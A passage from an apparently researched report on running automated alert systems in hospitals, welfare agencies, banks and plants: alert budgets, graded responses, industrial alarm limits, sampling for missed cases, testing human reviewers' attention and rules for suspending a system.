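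Once an organisation has paid for a system and trained its staff, it will be tempted to accept whatever false-alarm rate the trial finds. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that developers of an intensive-care model agree an alert budget with clinicians before they train it. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, giving 120 scores. If 5% of the scores raise an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, and at a precision of 20% about five of them are useless. If staff would accept at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on, the model needs an alert rate of no more than 1.7% and a precision of at least 33%. The figures are illustrative, and the proposal is untested.

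A limit on false alerts protects staff only if the plan also states what happens when the system exceeds it. For CHARTwatch, clinicians recommended no more than about two false alerts for each true one, and the developers chose a threshold that should have given a precision of 40%. Precision was 31% in the silent test and 27% in the first 19 months of live use, or 2.7 false alerts for each true one. The hospital used the system anyway. This may have been sensible, since a ward with an average of 84 patients received only 2.6 alerts a day. But the clinicians' ratio had been a design target, and the published account describes no consequence for missing it.

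An alert budget reflects what staff can handle, which may differ from what patients need. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a paper on predicting low blood pressure during surgery, acknowledges that its limits on false alerts do not account for the relative harm of missed and needless warnings. If acting on an alert is worthwhile at a probability of 5%, a unit that sets its threshold at 33% will discard many useful alerts. Hiring another nurse may be better than raising the threshold.

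### Responses that staff can undo

Once a system is live, an organisation can match each response to the strength of the evidence, so that a weak alert leads only to a step that is easy to reverse. The rule for acting on alerts, p > C ÷ (C + B), gives a threshold for each step. In this invented example, B is the €2,000 a welfare agency saves by stopping a fraudulent claim, and C, shown in the second column, is the total harm if the claim is honest.

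| Response to a fraud flag | Harm if the claim is honest | Probability of fraud needed |
|---|---|---|
| An official reads the file | €20 | 1% |
| The agency asks for a document | €100 | 5% |
| The agency holds one payment for a week | €1,000 | 33% |
| The agency demands years of benefits at once | €38,000 | 95% |

Each threshold is the probability of fraud above which a step is better than doing nothing. If two steps qualify and either would stop the fraud, the agency should take the gentler one. A flag that is right 12% of the time would justify reading the file and asking for a bank statement, but not holding a payment. If the statement contradicts the claim, the probability of fraud rises and the agency can move to the next step.

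Temporary steps should end automatically. If a payment hold lapses after a week unless an official renews it and gives a reason, a backlog cannot turn it into a six-month hold. Whoever reverses a step also has to tell everyone who acted on it, which is where the response at Kenwood failed.

At St. Michael's, an alert leads to checks of the patient's vital signs every four hours, which do little harm if the alert is false. Charge nurses also try to give high-risk patients to more experienced colleagues. Staff carried out the extra checks after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022. These figures show that staff will usually follow a mild response, but they do not measure whether patients benefited from it.

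*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) applies graded responses to disaster warnings. The system limits how many people an automated message can reach, allows time to withdraw it, and sends uncertain cases to a municipal official. Lim reports better outcomes in simulations, a 52-person study and a city pilot, but only for the system as a whole, so the results do not show how much these measures contributed. The case for graded responses still rests mainly on the decision rule and on expert judgement.

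Mild steps can be overused because they seem harmless. An agency that sends 50,000 letters asking for documents will frighten many honest people, and some will miss the deadline. A step that is easy to undo may also alarm outsiders, as American bomber crews could have done in 1980 when they started their engines after a false missile warning.

### Limits on alerts per person

Operators at chemical plants and refineries have long had to deal with too many alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. The usual limits now come from IEC 62682, an international standard; ISA-18.2, an American one; and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, which published the first widely used figures in 1999. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm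 Rationalisation* (2021) combines figures from all three.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms left active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (10 in EEMUA 191) | More than 20 |

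The target is an average of one alarm every ten minutes because an operator is assumed to need about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. Plants need separate limits on peaks because an average can hide them. An operator who receives 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift meets the target even if 50 of them arrive together. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* adds that people can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple.

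These limits have official backing but are based on expert opinion. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp writes that the targets come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote them, and that more research on human performance is needed to validate them. VanCamp sat on the ISA-18.2 committee and handled marketing for a maker of alarm systems, so he had little reason to understate the evidence.

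The IChemE Safety Centre says the benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms and that other industries must adjust them. A hospital could start by working out how many alerts its staff have time to check. If checking a sepsis alert takes ten minutes at the bedside and a nurse can spare an hour in a 12-hour shift, the limit is six alerts per nurse per shift, not the 72 that the industrial average would allow.

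The definition of an alarm may be more useful to other organisations than the numbers. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm indicates a problem that requires a timely response from the operator. VanCamp lists messages sent only for information among the common causes of excessive alarm rates. The gun alert that the Kenwood principal received "for awareness purposes" required no response from her, so by this definition she should not have received it as an alarm.

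Plants reduce their alarm rates by reviewing each alarm and repairing or removing those that go off most often. A handful of sensors often account for most of the total. This is harder with an opaque model, which has no list of separate alarms to review, but staff can still sort its alerts by camera, ward or patient. St. Michael's found that a few patients were generating very many alerts, so in March 2022 it began silencing each patient's alerts after the fifth. Staff could still see which patients were at high risk.

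Any method of reducing alerts can also remove true ones. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) simulated alarms for nine symptoms in cancer patients. When each symptom could trigger an alarm before 10% of treatments, staff would have received at least one alarm before 36%. The researchers then capped the overall rate at 10% by applying one risk threshold to every symptom. Precision rose for seven symptoms, but the system would have raised no alarms for nausea or anxiety, and a manager who looked only at the total number of alarms and their precision would have seen an improvement.

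Another method is to wait for repeated warnings. The program in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (2024) alerts staff only after a patient's score has crossed the threshold several times within a set period. This cut false alarms from 20% of patients without sepsis to 3%, but sensitivity fell from 93% to 88%. Judging by the accuracy figures, half of the test patients had sepsis. If the error rates were the same at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, as at Michigan, precision would rise from 26% to 67%. However, the program would miss some patients it would otherwise have caught, and alert staff later about others.

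Filtering may still leave too many alerts. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* (2026), removing faulty readings reduced the median number of alerts per patient per day from 74 to 67. Ignoring brief or minor deviations then reduced it to five. A nurse watching 20 such patients would still receive about 100 alerts a day.

### Sampling cases that raised no alert

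Limits on alerts make it more important to count misses. Hospitals can often count them from ordinary records, as the Philadelphia researchers did, because a cardiac arrest is hard to overlook. Fraud and money laundering may never be discovered unless someone searches the cases that raised no alert.

Banks use below-the-line testing to look for suspicious cases that their software misses. The software might raise an alert when a customer's cash deposits exceed a set amount. The bank takes a random sample of customers just below that amount, and investigators examine each one as if there had been an alert. If 2,000 customers fall in that band and investigators find six suspicious cases in a sample of 200, lowering the threshold to cover the whole band would add 2,000 alerts and about 60 suspicious cases, a precision of 3%. The bank can then decide whether finding those cases justifies the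 extra investigations.

A sample from just below the threshold cannot show how many cases the system misses altogether, because some may have very low scores. For that, the bank has to sample from everything that raised no alert. If it examines 1,000 transactions chosen at random from 100,000 and finds three real cases, the estimate is

(3 ÷ 1,000) × 100,000 = 300 misses.

Three is a small number, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 60 to 870. If the system's alerts led to 700 real cases over the same period, its estimated sensitivity is 700 ÷ 1,000, or 70%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 92%. Finding no real cases in the sample would not prove there were none, since the range would then run from zero to about 370.

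A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to examine. If the bank examined 10,000 transactions and found 30 real cases, the estimate would still be 300, with a range of about 200 to 430. At half an hour per transaction, the work would take 5,000 hours instead of 500. The bank could spread it over the year and combine the monthly results, as long as the software did not change during that time.

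The method also depends on investigators recognising real cases. If they overlook half of the real cases, the true number of misses is about 600. Sampling would therefore work badly for conversations that might reveal a planned attack, because investigators could not confirm a user's intent. It also does not help with very rare dangers. A sample of 1,000 images from school cameras would almost certainly contain no guns, however many the detector had missed that year.

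### What a human reviewer needs

Many organisations rely on a person to approve an alert before anything happens. To catch errors, that person needs time to check, evidence from outside the alert system (such as readings from an independent sensor), and the authority to refuse. To measure whether reviewers have these, an organisation can compare the time they spend on each alert with the time a proper check takes, ask them to note what they consulted besides the alert, and count how often someone overruled or bypassed a refusal.

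A reviewer who first sees a score of 90% may keep looking for a gun until something resembles one. Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement makes that judgement more independent, although the review takes a little longer.

Planted test cases can show whether reviewers are paying attention, which none of these measures does. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and record whether screeners notice them. A welfare agency could similarly mix 50 invented flags on honest claims into its reviewers' normal work. If reviewers confirm 15 of these flags, they are confirming about 30% of false flags, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45%. The agency should also plant some fraudulent claims, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

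Planted cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. They must also be impossible to mistake for real cases once the review is over. A school district that plants a picture of a gun needs to be certain that a reviewer who confirms it cannot trigger a call to the police. Frequent tests may also improve the attention they are supposed to measure, since a reviewer who sees a fake gun every day will probably look harder than one who expects to see a gun once in a career. That is a benefit if the tests continue, but the results will not show how attentive reviewers are without them.

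Reviewers' attention matters more as alerts become more accurate. In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney argues that each month of correct results gives operators another reason to stop checking. The column offers no data, but its argument is consistent with the experiment in which recruiters did worse with a better system. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 alerts are wrong and reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. An improved system makes only 30 errors, but reviewers who trust it catch just nine, so 21 get through and the better software does not reduce the number of people harmed.

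Coney recommends tracking how often people verify the system's confident results and how often this changes the outcome. If the rate of changed outcomes falls towards zero, either the system has improved or people have stopped checking. Planted cases can show which has happened, because attentive reviewers will still catch them. He would also give the auditing to someone who does not handle live alerts, since an operator with a long queue has a strong incentive to decide that the system can be trusted. That advice is sensible, but it rests on his judgement.

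### Outcome reviews that include ignored alerts

Organisations learn most about the alerts they act on, so they can misjudge how often alerts are correct unless they also check some of those they dismiss. Suppose staff receive 1,000 alerts, act on 200 and find that 120 of those (60%) were real dangers. They then follow up a random 100 of the 800 dismissed alerts and find that five were real, which suggests about 40 among all 800. That makes about 160 real dangers in 1,000 alerts, a precision of about 16%, and means staff are acting on about three quarters of the real dangers that the system detects.

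If precision is low, the threshold or the software may need to change, while the 40 unheeded alerts are a reason to ask why staff dismissed them. Staff may have had no time, or the dismissed cases may have looked alike, in which case staff need different training. Reviewers can investigate this only if the record shows what staff knew at the time.

An outcome review should include alerts that staff acted on, alerts they dismissed and cases that raised no alert. Reviewers should judge whether the danger was real without knowing which group a case came from, because knowing that a colleague dismissed an alert may influence them. Such a review takes staff away from other work and can expose mistakes that managers would prefer not to find. Reviewing only the alerts that ended in disaster would take less work, but it would not show how many similar alerts were false.

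There is little evidence about how well organisations do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of medical AI in use, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and plans for retiring models, but few studies of how organisations monitor and retire them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and auditing in software more generally. Many of those studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over a long period.

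### A rule for suspending the system

A review changes nothing if managers can always find a reason to carry on. A suspension rule sets out in advance which review results will stop the system, who has the power to stop it, and what must happen before it restarts. The person with that power should not be someone who bought the system or whose budget depends on it.

For example, a hospital that expects 30% of alerts to be correct could review them in batches of 100 and suspend the system if 20 or fewer in a batch were correct. If precision really is 30%, a batch will fail by chance about 2% of the time. At 2.6 alerts a day, the hospital would needlessly suspend the system about once every six years. If precision fell to 15%, the next full batch would have about a 93% chance of triggering a suspension. But if it fell only to 25%, each batch would have about a 15% chance of doing so, and the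 problem could last for many months.

Waiting for 100 alerts is also far too slow when the system breaks completely, as the kidney network did when it labelled every image as obstructed, so a second rule should cover sudden changes in the number of alerts. The right limit depends on the site's normal pattern. CHARTwatch sent no alerts on about one day in ten, so one day without alerts was normal there, but a week without any would have been a good reason to check the data supply. Organisations can also apply a rule before an update goes live. Nirujan and colleagues describe software that automatically blocks any new version that fails set safety requirements.

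A suspension rule based on precision would not identify a system that had stopped detecting real dangers, so the organisation also needs a rule based on missed dangers. It could suspend or repair the system when sampling suggests that sensitivity has fallen below an agreed level. For very rare dangers, the trigger would have to be a failed test with a staged danger. The agreed levels are matters of judgement, and suspension rules in general still rest on expert opinion.

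Suspending the system can cause harm, because real dangers will then raise no alerts. The plan needs a fallback, such as extra patrols or more frequent checks of patients, and enough staff to carry it out. The CHARTwatch team prepared messages to tell doctors and nurses when the system was down and when it was working again. Without such a message, staff may take the lack of alerts as a sign that their patients are safe.
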